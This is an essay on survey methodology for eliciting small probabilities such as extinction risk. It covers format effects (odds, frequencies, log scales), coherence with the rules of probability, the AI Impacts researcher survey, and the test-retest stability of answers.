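An experiment like this need not be large. Even if the answers within each group had a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, 200 people per group would give a standard error of only 0.3 orders of magnitude for the difference between two groups, so researchers would easily detect effects of the size in the table. The four groups would total 800 people, fewer than the organisers had already recruited. Answers of 0% would need separate treatment, but researchers could compare medians, or the share of each group that answered below 1 in 10,000.

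One reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement thought the examples of rare events had caused most of the drop in the answers, while another thought odds would lower the answers even with very few examples. They proposed testing rare events written as percentages against odds shown beside common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100).

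An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's experts, most of whom already had considered views, and among superforecasters, who are more at ease with numbers. That is plausible, but a smaller effect could still be large. If the superforecasters' median of 0.38% fell by three orders of magnitude, half as many as the public's answer did, it would be about 1 in 260,000. At the time of the interview, the organisers hadn't asked either group the odds question.

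In a post written with the institute about its next steps, Avital Morris describes a plan to test whether well-paid top forecasters give consistent answers about tiny probabilities, and whether those answers are accurate in simulated worlds where researchers know the truth. The institute was also considering a method from psychophysics, the study of how people perceive quantities such as brightness. The researcher names an event, such as a lightning strike, and asks whether the catastrophe is more or less likely, rather than asking for a number.

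Morris also explains why it matters for policy whether forecasters can tell small probabilities apart. Some supporters of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters can't distinguish 0.001% from 0.000001%, a government should treat the lower forecast as if it were the higher one, which is a thousand times greater.

In the interview, Karger describes an experiment led by his colleague Pavel Atanasov on how people forecast events of low and medium probability. After a few hundred people had made forecasts, some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others, though Karger warns that this might not hold up.

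### When reference events help

Karger demonstrated the possible benefit during the interview by asking the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that a person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed below 1 in a million. Karger then told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000. Rodriguez reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning, and changed her estimate to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000, so her first guess was too low by a factor of at least 20 and her second by a factor of 1.4.

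Here a reference event moved the estimate up, towards the truth, which suggests that the method doesn't always lower answers. This is only one case, though, and Karger picked a reference event whose probability was within a factor of six of the right answer. Rodriguez also knew something relevant about allergies and stings. For extinction, nobody knows which reference events have probabilities close to the right answer, and hardly anyone knows facts that would help them judge whether AI is more or less dangerous than lightning.

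Reference numbers can also mislead people about risks that can be counted. In their 1978 study of causes of death, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues told some people that about 50,000 Americans died in motor vehicle accidents each year, and told others that about 1,000 died from electrocution. Both facts were correct, but the people who heard the larger number gave estimates a few times higher for most of the other causes.

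In *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001), Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman tested what people need to make sense of small probabilities. They described a chemical plant with a yearly probability of a fatal accident of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. People who saw only one of these numbers rated the plants as about equally risky, despite the hundredfold difference between the highest and lowest probabilities. Adding a single familiar risk, such as the chance of dying in a car accident, was not enough for people to distinguish between the plants. They did distinguish between them after reading fuller descriptions of accidents at several points on the scale, which let them consult their own feelings about each situation.

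The tournament's list was closer to the minimal version of this help. A line reading "1 in 300,000: dying from lightning" gives a number and an event, but very little sense of how worrying a 1 in 300,000 risk should be. Respondents may have gathered that rare events come with large numbers, and then written a large number. That would explain why the probabilities they gave were so small, even if they saw no difference between 1 in 3 million and 1 in 30 million.

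### Counts instead of percentages

A frequency question asks for a count, such as how many people out of 100,000 will die of a disease. Some psychologists think people reason better about counts because counts resemble experience. But people give inconsistent answers to equivalent frequency questions.

In *Judged Lethality* (1983), Baruch Fischhoff and Don MacGregor asked people how deadly various illnesses were, using four mathematically equivalent wordings. People asked how many die for every 100,000 who catch influenza gave an average answer of 393. Those told how many people caught influenza in a year and asked how many of them died gave answers equivalent to 6 per 100,000. Those asked how many people survive for each one who dies, a question close to the odds format, gave answers equivalent to 26 per 100,000. The highest answers, equivalent to 511 per 100,000, came from people who estimated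 the number of survivors. The actual rate was about 1 per 100,000.

The wording changed the answer by a factor of up to 85, for an illness that most respondents had probably had. All four wordings gave overestimates, by factors ranging from 6 to about 500.

In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (2000), Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor gave forensic psychologists and psychiatrists summaries of real patients and asked how likely each was to harm someone within six months of leaving hospital. On average, the clinicians gave lower estimates when they answered in frequencies than in percentages.

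But the same clinicians considered a patient more dangerous when a given likelihood came from a frequency scale. In a related test, 41% of clinicians refused to discharge a patient when told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence. Among others told that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so, 21% refused. Slovic and colleagues suggest that "20 out of 100" makes people picture actual attackers, while "20%" remains abstract.

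That may be part of why frequency answers are lower. If a count feels more alarming than the equivalent percentage, a person who wants to express mild concern will choose a smaller count. Big numbers seem to have some of this effect on their own. Kimihiko Yamagishi (1997) found that people rated a disease that kills 1,286 out of 10,000 as riskier than one that kills 24.14 out of 100, although the second is almost twice as deadly.

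In a more recent test, reported in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who use Scotland's avalanche forecasts. In March and April 2021, they asked how likely a person crossing a large, steep slope was to trigger an avalanche at each of the scale's five danger levels. They randomly assigned people to answer with a percentage, a number of slopes out of 100, or a number of days out of 100, all on a slider that stopped only at whole numbers.

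At the lowest danger level, people gave lower answers in both frequency formats than in percentages. At the next level, only answers given as a count of days were clearly lower, and at the top three levels answers were much the same in all formats. Answers in the two frequency formats never differed significantly. Even where the effect was strongest, the format explained only about 11% of the variation in people's answers.

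Ebert and colleagues found a more consistent difference when they asked what the words in avalanche forecasts meant. People who answered in frequencies took "possible" to mean 28 avalanches per 100 slopes on average, "likely" to mean 50 and "very likely" to mean 72. The averages were about 12 to 15 points higher among people who answered with a percentage chance or a degree of certainty from 0 to 100. The researchers suggest that people using frequencies start by thinking of an avalanche and then consider how rarely one happens over 100 slopes.

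These differences are real but small compared with the errors. At the middle danger level, "considerable", the median answer was 50 in 100. Other avalanche researchers consider 1 in 100 a reasonable upper limit for a fresh slope at that level. Nineteen professional avalanche forecasters, who answered in frequencies, also gave a median of 50 in 100. Switching between percentages and frequencies would not have corrected an answer that was at least 50 times too high.

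### Scales with more room at the bottom

The slider probably contributed to those errors. Estimates of how much the danger rises from each level to the next range from a factor of 2 to a factor of 10. If it triples each time, the five levels fit on a slider whose lowest non-zero answer is 1 only as 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81. With a constant factor of 3.2 or more, the top level would be over 100. The median answers were 5, 22, 50, 70 and 90, which are fairly even steps. People who see five levels and a line from 0 to 100 can easily assume that the levels are supposed to fill the line.

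Slovic and colleagues asked clinicians to judge how likely patients were to be violent. Some chose from a list of probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and others from a list with many options for small values. Those with the second list gave the same patients lower probabilities. The effect persisted when clinicians answered in frequencies and when they were taught how to make such judgements. They were experienced specialists considering a common problem in their own profession, so knowing the subject doesn't stop the scale from influencing people's answers.

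A list with small values can also correct an error, because it lets people who believe a probability is small report it. Steven Woloshin, Lisa Schwartz and colleagues designed a scale for this purpose in *A New Scale for Assessing Perceptions of Chance* (2000). It is a line from 0 to 100% with a drawing of a magnifying glass over the part between 0 and 1%, which spreads that part out so that people can mark values well below 1%. On an ordinary 10-centimetre line, everything below 1% fits into one millimetre. The researchers compared their scale with a plain line and with a blank to fill in after "1 in", the format the tournament later used. The fill-in format did worse than either line on most measures.

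A logarithmic scale applies the same idea to the whole line, with each step a factor of ten. One advantage is that random mistakes distort the mean less. Suppose people believe the chance is 1 in 10,000, but half answer one step too high (1 in 1,000) and half answer one step too low (1 in 100,000). The mean is about 0.05%, five times too high. If the same people used a percentage scale, which stops at 0, and missed by five points in either direction, the mean would be about 2.5%, which is 250 times too high. The median or the average order of magnitude on the logarithmic scale would be exactly right.

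A logarithmic scale can never reach zero, so the designer must choose where it ends, and that choice affects the answers. Someone with no idea who marks the middle of a percentage scale answers 50%. The middle of a logarithmic scale that runs from certainty to 1 in a million is 1 in 1,000. If the scale runs to 1 in 10 billion, the middle is 1 in 100,000, so the longer scale lowers the uninformed answer by a factor of 100. The Dutch flood survey also showed that a logarithmic scale doesn't guarantee accuracy.

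### The "1 in X" effect

In *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities* (2011), Stefania Pighin and colleagues gave people medical risks either as "1 in X", such as 1 in 12, or as an equal ratio with a larger first number, such as 10 in 120. People considered the risk greater, and worried more about it, when they read it as "1 in X". The researchers recommended that doctors avoid the "1 in X" format.

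In *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon* (2014), Miroslav Sirota and colleagues tried to replicate the finding. Three of their five experiments produced no statistically significant effect. When they combined their data with those of Pighin's team, 1,131 people in all, they found strong evidence that the effect exists but is smaller than first reported. The average difference was 0.42 standard deviations, which psychologists usually class as small to moderate.

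Survey respondents work in the opposite direction, turning a feeling into a probability. If "1 in 50" sounds worse than "2%", a slightly worried person will give a lower probability when answering in odds than in percentages. This matches the direction of the tournament's result, but an effect of less than half a standard deviation on a scale of worry is far too small to explain a drop of almost six orders of magnitude.

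People also make mistakes with "1 in X" odds because a larger X means a smaller chance. When Isaac Lipkus and colleagues (2001) asked well-educated adults which was the biggest risk, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10, about a fifth got it wrong. In an extinction survey, someone very worried about AI could write "1 in 1,000,000" because a million is a big number. If a fifth of respondents made this mistake, the median could move, and the pollster couldn't identify them without a test question.

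### Is one of the answers the real belief?

Respondents with a definite probability in mind should have given roughly the same answer in every format. By that test, the tournament's public sample did not have definite probabilities in mind. Answers differed much less between formats in the avalanche study, where many respondents had more than 20 years of winter mountain experience, but its 0 to 100 slider also limited how far answers could fall. Odds can be arbitrarily small, so people with vague beliefs about an unfamiliar event can give almost any answer.

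People's comparisons between risks mostly stay the same when the format changes. In both of the tournament's surveys, people attributed around half or two-fifths of the total danger to AI, and avalanche forecast users ranked the danger levels in the same order whichever format they used. But clinicians' feelings about dangerous patients didn't match a fixed probability, since they found the same 20% alarming in one format and tolerable in the other.

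Accuracy on questions with known answers could still be a reason to prefer one format. Karger suggests starting with events such as lightning deaths, for which last year's data are a good guide, and working up to the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now, for which the data are a weaker guide. If odds with reference events were the most accurate format at each stage, that would be a reason to use them for extinction too. But the results would support the format's accuracy only for events that resemble the test questions, and Karger describes the step to events without any base rate as very hard to understand.

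Karger also suggests that people's opinions about what to do might vary much less with the format than their probabilities do. If so, a respondent could support the same precautions whether they had just written 2% or 1 in 30 million, which would be a problem for anyone who wanted to use either number in a cost-benefit calculation. Both answers are attempts to put a number on something like "very unlikely". The respondent had not decided beforehand whether that meant one chance in fifty or one in many millions, so neither answer is their true probability.

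## Do the answers obey the rules of probability?

As Tversky and Kahneman (1983) explain, the rules of probability only restrict how a person's probabilities can relate to one another, so nobody can use them to work out the chance of human extinction. A respondent can put the chance of AI-caused extinction at 2% or at 1 in 30 million without breaking the rules, but not above their own figure for extinction from any cause. A pollster can check this by asking the same person for both figures.

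### A narrower event and a wider one

If every case of *A* is also a case of *B*, then *A* cannot be more probable than *B*. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's best-known test of this rule used an imaginary woman called Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cared about discrimination. People ranked "Linda is a feminist bank teller" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* reports that psychologists have replicated the error many times.

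Critics replied that the experiment's contrived story made people seem less sensible than they are. Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird (2012), in *The Probabilities of Unique Events*, asked 39 people about real possibilities instead. For each of 16 pairs of events, people gave the probability of each event and of both together. Their average estimates were 15% for the United States adopting an open-border policy, 46% for it making English the official language, and 26% for both, even though both together can't be likelier than open borders alone.

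These answers can also break the rules less visibly. The chance that neither event happens is 1 − P(*A*) − P(*B*) + P(*A* and *B*), and it can't be negative. Someone who answers 70% for *A*, 75% for *B* and 40% for both has left −5% for "neither". Participants broke at least one of these rules on 56% of the problems. Khemlani and colleagues calculated that random whole numbers from 0 to 100 would break them about 67% of the time, so people did only slightly better than random. They agreed to some extent about which events were likelier, so they weren't simply guessing. For the chance of both events, they often seem to have chosen a number between their answers for the two.

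Answers can also obey the rules and still make no sense. On average, people gave a 39% chance that terrorists would use a nuclear weapon within ten years, a 27% chance that terrorism would fall substantially over the same period, and a 26% chance that both would happen. Those averages break no rule, but they imply that if terrorism fell substantially, the chance of a nuclear attack by terrorists would be about 96% (26 ÷ 27).

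### An event and its opposite

An event either happens or doesn't, so P(*A*) + P(not *A*) = 1. Researchers disagree about how well people's answers follow this rule. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler concluded in *Support Theory* (1994) that they do. But David Mandel, who studies the judgement of intelligence analysts, notes in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* that most studies have found totals below 1. In one experiment the average total was 0.916.

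Other questions produce probabilities that add up to more than 1. In *Life Expectancy as a Constructed Belief* (2013), John Payne and colleagues asked some people for the chance that they would live to a given age, and others for the chance that they would die by it. Life expectancies calculated from the "live to" answers were about seven to nine years longer than those from the "die by" answers. A pollster can likewise ask for the chance that humanity dies out by 2100 or the chance that it is still here.

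A total of 0.916 falls 8.4 percentage points short of 1. That error is small for an event with a probability near 50%, but it is larger than the 5% that the tournament's public sample gave to extinction from any cause. Someone who gives extinction 5% and survival 90% may think the chance of extinction is 5%, 10%, or something else.

### The parts and the whole

If the causes *A*₁ to *A*ₙ exclude one another and cover every way in which *A* can happen, then P(*A*₁) + … + P(*A*ₙ) = P(*A*). Witteman, Renooij and Koele (2007), in *Medicine in words and numbers*, tested whether the estimates of 86 Dutch general practitioners, who judge such probabilities as part of their work, followed this rule. Each doctor read three descriptions of patients and judged how likely various illnesses were, assuming the patient had only one of them. A short list had two named illnesses and "other". A long list had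 the same two, three more named illnesses, and "other". The last four entries on the long list together cover the same illnesses as "other" on the short list.

| Patient | "Other", short list | Same illnesses, long list | Total, short list | Total, long list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 123% | 122% | 182% |
| 2 | 33% | 84% | 121% | 168% |
| 3 | 37% | 112% | 121% | 198% |

Each total should be 100%. The doctors' totals were higher than that even with three options, and with six options their total for the third patient was close to 200%.

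The doctors marked their answers on a line labelled with words, numbers or both, and the researchers measured the marks with a ruler. For 12 other patients, where each doctor judged a single probability, the labels made no significant difference. But for the third patient in the table, doctors who saw only words gave the four long-list entries a total of 128%, compared with 88% for those who saw only numbers. Numbers may have helped doctors notice that their total was approaching 100%, but the total for "other" on the short numerical list was only 30%.

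In an earlier study by Donald Redelmeier and colleagues, doctors who read the first of these descriptions were told to keep their total at or below 100%. The share for "other" still rose from 50% to 69% when the researchers named more illnesses. When Witteman and colleagues rescaled their results to add up to 100%, they got the same averages. Requiring a total makes the probabilities add up correctly, but the list still affects the answer, as in the experiments on partition dependence.

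### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler's explanation is that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has a level of support, *s*, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of *A* rather than its alternative *B* is

P(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) ÷ (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)).

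Under this formula, the answers for an event and its opposite always add up to 1. But listing the parts of *A*, which support theorists such as Brenner and Koehler call "unpacking", can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked or make them easier to picture. That increases *s*(*A*) and so raises the judged probability of *A*. Unpacking *B* lowers it.

In *Unpacking, Repacking, and Anchoring* (1997), Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky refined the theory by separating two ways of naming the parts. A pollster can list them within one question or ask about each on its own, and asking separately should raise the total at least as much:

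*s*(*A*) ≤ *s*(*A*₁ or *A*₂) ≤ *s*(*A*₁) + *s*(*A*₂).

Suppose a respondent gives "human extinction by 2100" a support of 5, against 95 for survival, and so answers 5%. Without learning anything new, the same person then thinks about each cause in turn and finds a support of 3 for AI, 1 for an asteroid, and 2 each for nuclear war, a pandemic, climate change and "something else", which makes 12. If the pollster asks about each cause separately, with a support of 95 for the opposite each time, the answers are about 3% for AI, 1% for an asteroid and 2% for each of the others, a total of about 12%. If the pollster lists all the causes in one question, the answer can be anywhere from 5% to about 11% (12 ÷ 107).

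In *Are risk assessments of a terrorist attack coherent?* (2005), Mandel found that people gave a terrorist attack a higher probability when the description divided it into subtypes, even though "a terrorist attack" already included all of them.

Random error can produce a similar gap between parts and whole. Under the noise formula of Costello and Watts, with an error rate of *d*, the average estimates for *n* mutually exclusive causes whose true total is *P* add up to *P* + *nd* − 2*dP*. This exceeds the average estimate for the whole by (*n* − 1)*d*. With six causes and an error rate of 1.4%, the excess is 7 points, matching the gap between 5% and 12% above. For an event and its opposite, the errors cancel, so the two estimates add up to 1 on average.

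Asking a single question that lists the causes would help to separate the explanations. Because people give only one estimate, the simplest noise model predicts the same answer as for the plain question, whereas support theory predicts a higher one. Mandel's result favours support theory. But Steven Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found that listing typical examples made no difference and listing unusual ones lowered people's answers. A pollster who asked about extinction "from a supervolcano, a gamma-ray burst or any other cause" might therefore get a lower figure than one who asked about extinction without listing causes.

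### The extinction questions for AI researchers

In a 2023 survey reported by Grace and colleagues, AI Impacts randomly divided researchers into groups and gave each group one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly every respondent also answered a fourth question, in which they had to suppose that high-level machine intelligence would exist and divide 100% among its possible long-run effects, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

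| What people judged | People | Mean | Median | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| High-level machine intelligence has extremely bad effects | 2,704 | 9.0% | 5% | 38% |

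Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction. People could also use an obedient AI system to design a weapon that kills everyone. The median answer to the question about control should therefore have been lower, but it was twice as high. In 2022, the medians were also 10% for the question about control and 5% for the question about AI advances, in groups of 162 and 149 people.

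The medians exaggerate the difference. The share of people who answered 10% or more was 47% for the wider question and 51% for the narrower one. Because those shares fall on either side of half, the median jumped from one popular round number to the next. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points. Given how widely the answers varied, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred surveys, so the wording probably did raise the answers a little.

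Researchers may have found a disaster easier to imagine once the question supplied a mechanism, as in the Linda problem. They may also have read the question as a conditional one, "If humans can't control advanced AI, how likely is extinction?", and a higher answer to that would be coherent.

Each person saw only one of the three versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. If the groups are alike, a gap between them shows that some people would have given conflicting answers if asked both questions, but not who or how many. Even without a gap, many people's answers could conflict. Suppose half of a population would answer 1% to the wider question and 10% to the narrower one, and the other half would do the reverse. Two random groups would both average about 5.5%, although half the population would be breaking the rule.

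Asking the same person both versions of a question gives direct evidence of coherence, but people may notice the connection and adjust their second answer. The result then shows how coherent people can be with a hint, which most polls don't provide.

The fourth question comes closer to testing individuals, because almost everyone who answered it also answered one of the other three. Answers to those three average about 16.6% across the groups. Extinction or permanent disempowerment is presumably "extremely bad", so if only high-level machine intelligence could cause an outcome that bad, the fourth answer should be at least as high as the others, but its mean was 9.0%. One person's two answers can differ by at most 100 points, so at least about 7% of the researchers must have contradicted themselves.

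A researcher's answers don't contradict each other if the researcher believes that less capable AI might cause the disaster, or that disempowerment wouldn't be so bad, and a few surely do. More likely, the question format causes most of the gap. People who must divide 100% among several outcomes have to leave room for the good ones, but people asked only about extinction don't.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' FAQ that the results support a median of "at least 5%" for all AI-caused disasters of this kind, because researchers who see a 5% chance within 100 years must see at least a 5% chance overall. That would follow if their answers were coherent. But the same reasoning, applied to the question about control, gives a median of at least 10% for disasters of every kind, and the 1,321 people who answered the question about all such disasters had a median of 5%.

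### The size of the disaster

A disaster that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million, so the chance of at least 10 million deaths can't be lower than the chance of at least 800 million. How much higher it should be depends on how often a disaster that kills 10 million people would go on to kill 800 million.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament defined a nuclear catastrophe as one that killed at least 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. The nuclear experts' median probability by 2100 was 8%, and the superforecasters' was 4%. In a later study with the Open Nuclear Network, a non-profit, the Forecasting Research Institute lowered the threshold to 10 million deaths and asked about the period up to 2045. The experts in that study gave 5% and the superforecasters 1%.

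If we assume a constant yearly risk to adjust for the different horizons, the tournament's 8% and 4% by 2100 become roughly 2% and 1% by 2045. With a threshold 80 times lower, the experts' probability was only about 2.5 times higher, and the superforecasters' was almost the same. Taken together, the superforecasters' medians imply that almost every nuclear war that kills 10 million people goes on to kill 800 million, more than the combined population of the United States and Russia. Famine after a large war could kill that many, but a limited exchange could easily kill far fewer.

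The comparison involves different people in different years, so it is weak evidence against any of them, but it does fit the pattern of scope insensitivity. In a well-known study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. Each person saw only one of the numbers, and the average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People may do better when they see the sizes side by side. For example, the tournament's participants judged both catastrophe and extinction from AI, and they gave extinction a much lower probability.

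The questions in AI Impacts' survey combine extinction with disempowerment, so their answers can't be compared in this way. Grace acknowledges that it isn't clear how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, and that some respondents wrote about other disasters in their comments.

### Which formats allow a check?

Pollsters can test all three rules only if people answer in numbers.

| Format | Narrower and wider event | Event and its opposite | Parts and whole |
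|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Yes to the narrower and no to the wider is an error | Yes to both is an error | No check |
| Worded scale | A stronger word for the narrower event is an error | "Likely" for both is an error | No check |
| Time period | An earlier date for the narrower event is an error | No check | No check |
| Percentage | Full check | Full check | Full check, apart from rounding |
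| Odds | Full check | Impractical, since 99.99% is "1 in 1.0001" | Full check after conversion |

Rounding can make coherent beliefs look incoherent. A person who gives each of six causes a 0.4% chance but answers in whole numbers will write 0% for each and 2% for the total. Bands instead hide errors, because different answers can fall in the same band. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median answer before the Harvard event about AI and extinction was in the 40–60% band. Two answers in that band could conflict by nearly 20 points without anyone being able to tell.

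People also seem more coherent when a format gives them fewer possible answers. In a second experiment by Khemlani and colleagues, 18 people broke the rules of probability on 68% of problems when they answered in percentages, and on 34% when they chose from seven phrases between "impossible" and "certain". Part of that improvement is only apparent, because a small inconsistency disappears when both answers round to the same phrase.

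*Cognitive Abilities, Monitoring Confidence, and Control Thresholds Explain Individual Differences* describes a test of whether a person's probabilities are consistent with each other. People estimate the chance that each of ten events will happen to them within a year and within five years. They score a point for each event whose one-year probability is no higher than its five-year probability. They can earn six more points for giving narrower events, such as dying in a terrorist attack, probabilities no higher than those of broader ones, such as dying of any cause. The last four points are for giving opposite events probabilities that add up to 100%. Anyone who answers "50" to all 20 questions gets full marks. Since "50" is the most common way to say "I don't know", a high score alone is poor evidence that someone has thought about the risks.

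### Does correcting the answers make them more accurate?

A researcher can adjust incoherent answers until they obey the rules. For an event and its opposite, the simplest method splits the error equally between them. If someone gives extinction 5% and survival 90%, each gets half of the missing 5 points, making them 7.5% and 92.5%. De Finetti showed that this kind of correction reduces the total squared error whatever happens. Here it falls by 0.00125 whether or not humanity survives.

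That guarantee covers the two answers together. The correction raised the probability of extinction from 5% to 7.5%. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, this made the number a policymaker wants less accurate, and the improvement came entirely from the answer about survival.

With several causes, researchers also have to choose among corrections. The respondent in the earlier example gave 5% for extinction overall, but the answers for its six causes added up to 12%. Sharing the 7-point gap equally among the seven answers lowers each cause by one point and raises the overall figure to 6%. AI falls from 3% to 2%, and an asteroid falls from 1% to zero, which implies that an asteroid could not cause extinction. Shrinking the causes in proportion until they add up to 5% instead leaves AI at 1.25% and an asteroid at about 0.4%. Both sets of numbers obey the rules of probability, so researchers need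 some other reason to prefer one.

Adjusting people's answers to obey the rules of probability has worked well where researchers know the correct answers. In *Improving probability judgment in intelligence analysis* (2020), Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin found that teaching intelligence analysts a structured technique didn't make their judgements more accurate and made them less coherent. Adjusting the judgements to be coherent and averaging them across analysts improved accuracy a great deal.

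Researchers can also give more weight to people whose original answers were more coherent. *The wisdom of the coherent* (2024), by Collins, Mandel and colleagues, tested this on general-knowledge questions and on problems that required people to combine statistics. It often made the average more accurate, because coherent people tended to know more or because following the rules of probability helped solve the problem. Some versions that relied heavily on the most coherent people made the average less accurate.

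Neither reason clearly applies to extinction, where no problem has a known solution and nobody has shown that coherent respondents know more. Weighting answers by coherence would also favour people who gave the matter little thought. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, an estimated 13% of American adults put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly zero. Anyone who also answered zero for every other cause and for the total would be perfectly coherent and would receive the greatest weight.

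## Do people give the same answer twice?

Someone can give a coherent set of probabilities in March and a very different but equally coherent set in June. To detect this, researchers have to ask the same people the same questions again. They usually summarise the results with a *test-retest correlation*, which measures how well people's earlier answers predict their later ones.

### How to read a test-retest correlation

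A correlation of 1 means that the earlier answers predict the later ones perfectly, and 0 means that they don't help predict them. If the correlation is 0.5 and the average and spread of the answers stay the same, people who answered 20 points above the average in the earlier interview will average about 10 points above it in the later one.

A simple model treats every answer as a belief plus a random error, with a fresh error each time. If nobody's belief changes between the interviews, the correlation is

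*r* = *B* ÷ (*B* + *E*),

where *B* is the variance of people's beliefs (the square of their standard deviation) and *E* is the variance of the errors. A correlation of 0.5 then means that half of the variation in the answers is error.

The correlation also depends on how much people disagree. If the errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, the correlation is 0.94 when people's beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points, but only 0.5 when their beliefs have a standard deviation of 5. A low correlation can therefore mean that people mostly agree. The correlation would be 1 even if everybody doubled their answer, so a high correlation doesn't rule out a large change.

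For rare events, the correlation between the percentages people give in two interviews can make their answers look far more consistent than they are. Suppose 90 people in a sample of 100 think extinction is very unlikely, and at each interview they pick a random number between 1 in a million and 1 in 100, with every order of magnitude equally likely. The other ten answer 50% both times. The correlation is above 0.99, even though most of the sample answered at random within that range. The correlation between the logarithms of the answers is about 0.5.

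### The same question, half an hour later

In 2002, interviewers for the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, asked people for the percentage chance that blue-chip shares would be worth more in a year, and the chance that they would rise by at least 10%. About 30 minutes and 60 questions later, they asked a small, randomly chosen group the same questions again. The next table, from *Household Stock Market Beliefs and Learning* (Kézdi and Willis, 2011), shows the results for about 200 people aged 55 to 64.

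| | Shares rise | Shares rise by at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer, main interview | 48.6% | 39.6% |
| Average answer, half an hour later | 47.9% | 33.4% |
| People who gave the same answer twice | 27% | 18% |
| Average gap between a person's two answers | 23 points | 24 points |
| Test-retest correlation | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Nearly three-quarters of people changed their answer to the simpler question, and the average gap between a person's two answers was 23 points. The overall average moved by less than one point, so a pollster who saw only the averages would conclude that opinion was very stable. If people had picked both answers at random from the answers in the sample, the average gap would have been roughly 30 points, and about one in ten people would have given the same answer twice. The real answers were more consistent than that, but not by a wide margin.

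People could not have learned enough about the stock market in half an hour to explain such changes in their answers. Kézdi and Willis found that the size of the gap between a person's two answers was unrelated to anything they measured, including education, wealth and scores on cognitive tests.

The answers still contained information about groups. Share owners gave an average answer of 55%, compared with 45% for non-owners, and people who gave higher answers were more likely to own shares. Averaging over many respondents removes much of the random error, so a group's average can be informative even when each person's answer is a poor guide to that person's belief. Answers about extinction can't be checked against a behavior like share ownership.

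### Non-attitudes

The political scientist Philip Converse gave a more radical explanation for unstable answers, that many people have no opinion for the question to measure. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, their answers changed so much that they looked almost random. Converse called such opinions "non-attitudes" in a 1970 essay, which the biographical article *Philip Converse* describes.

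Converse tested a model in which some people have a fixed opinion and everyone else answers as if tossing a coin. If 20 people out of 100 have a fixed opinion, then of the 80 coin-tossers, 40 should change sides between 1956 and 1958, and 40 should give the same answer twice by chance. The group that changed sides contains only coin-tossers, so half of them should change again by 1960. The group that gave the same answer twice contains the 20 people with fixed opinions and 40 coin-tossers, so about 67% of them should repeat the answer in 1960. On a question about the government's role in electric power and housing, the actual answers followed this pattern almost exactly. On other issues the fit was looser, so a few people may really have changed their minds.

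*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* reanalyses the same interviews and rejects the conclusion that only 20% to 30% of Americans had true attitudes. People's answers can change without being random. For example, someone who mildly supports a policy may say "agree" one year and "not sure" the next.

Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 1% in one survey and 3% in the next is probably expressing the same vague belief that it is very unlikely. If they answer 1% and then 60%, they more likely have no belief about it. A test-retest correlation for the whole sample mixes both kinds of change, so researchers should also publish how much each person's answer changed.

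### Are worded scales more stable than percentages?

The best comparison of formats is in *Measuring Subjective Survival Expectations* (de Bresser, 2019). Dutch adults judged their own chances of living to a given age in two surveys in the same month, usually June of 2011 or 2012. One survey asked for a percentage, and the other asked for a number from 0 ("no chance at all") to 10 ("absolutely certain"). The correlation between the two sets of answers ranged from 0.53 to 0.68 across ages and both sexes. Only about 20% of the pairs of answers were identical.

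Rounding could explain much of the disagreement. A 6 on the shorter scale could stand for anything from 55% to 65%. Allowing for that, 24% to 37% of the pairs agree, depending on the age in the question. If we also assume that people rounded as heavily as their answers permit, so that 50% could mean anything from 25% to 75%, 61% to 77% agree. People who waited longer between the surveys didn't change their answers more, which suggests that the changes came from error rather than new information.

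Both formats did about equally well on missing answers, internal consistency and the share of people who answered 50%. But the average answers sometimes differed. For the chance of living to 85 or 90, they were about 10 percentage points higher on the scale from 0 to 10 than on the other scale. Neither scale was consistently closer to the official life tables.

People's overall outlook was much more stable than their individual answers. When de Bresser combined each person's answers to several questions, the part of the outlook that age, health and other characteristics didn't explain correlated at 0.87 between the surveys. We would expect this if combining answers cancels many of their errors. For example, if a single answer has a test-retest correlation of 0.5, the average of four equally reliable answers with independent errors has a correlation of 0.8.

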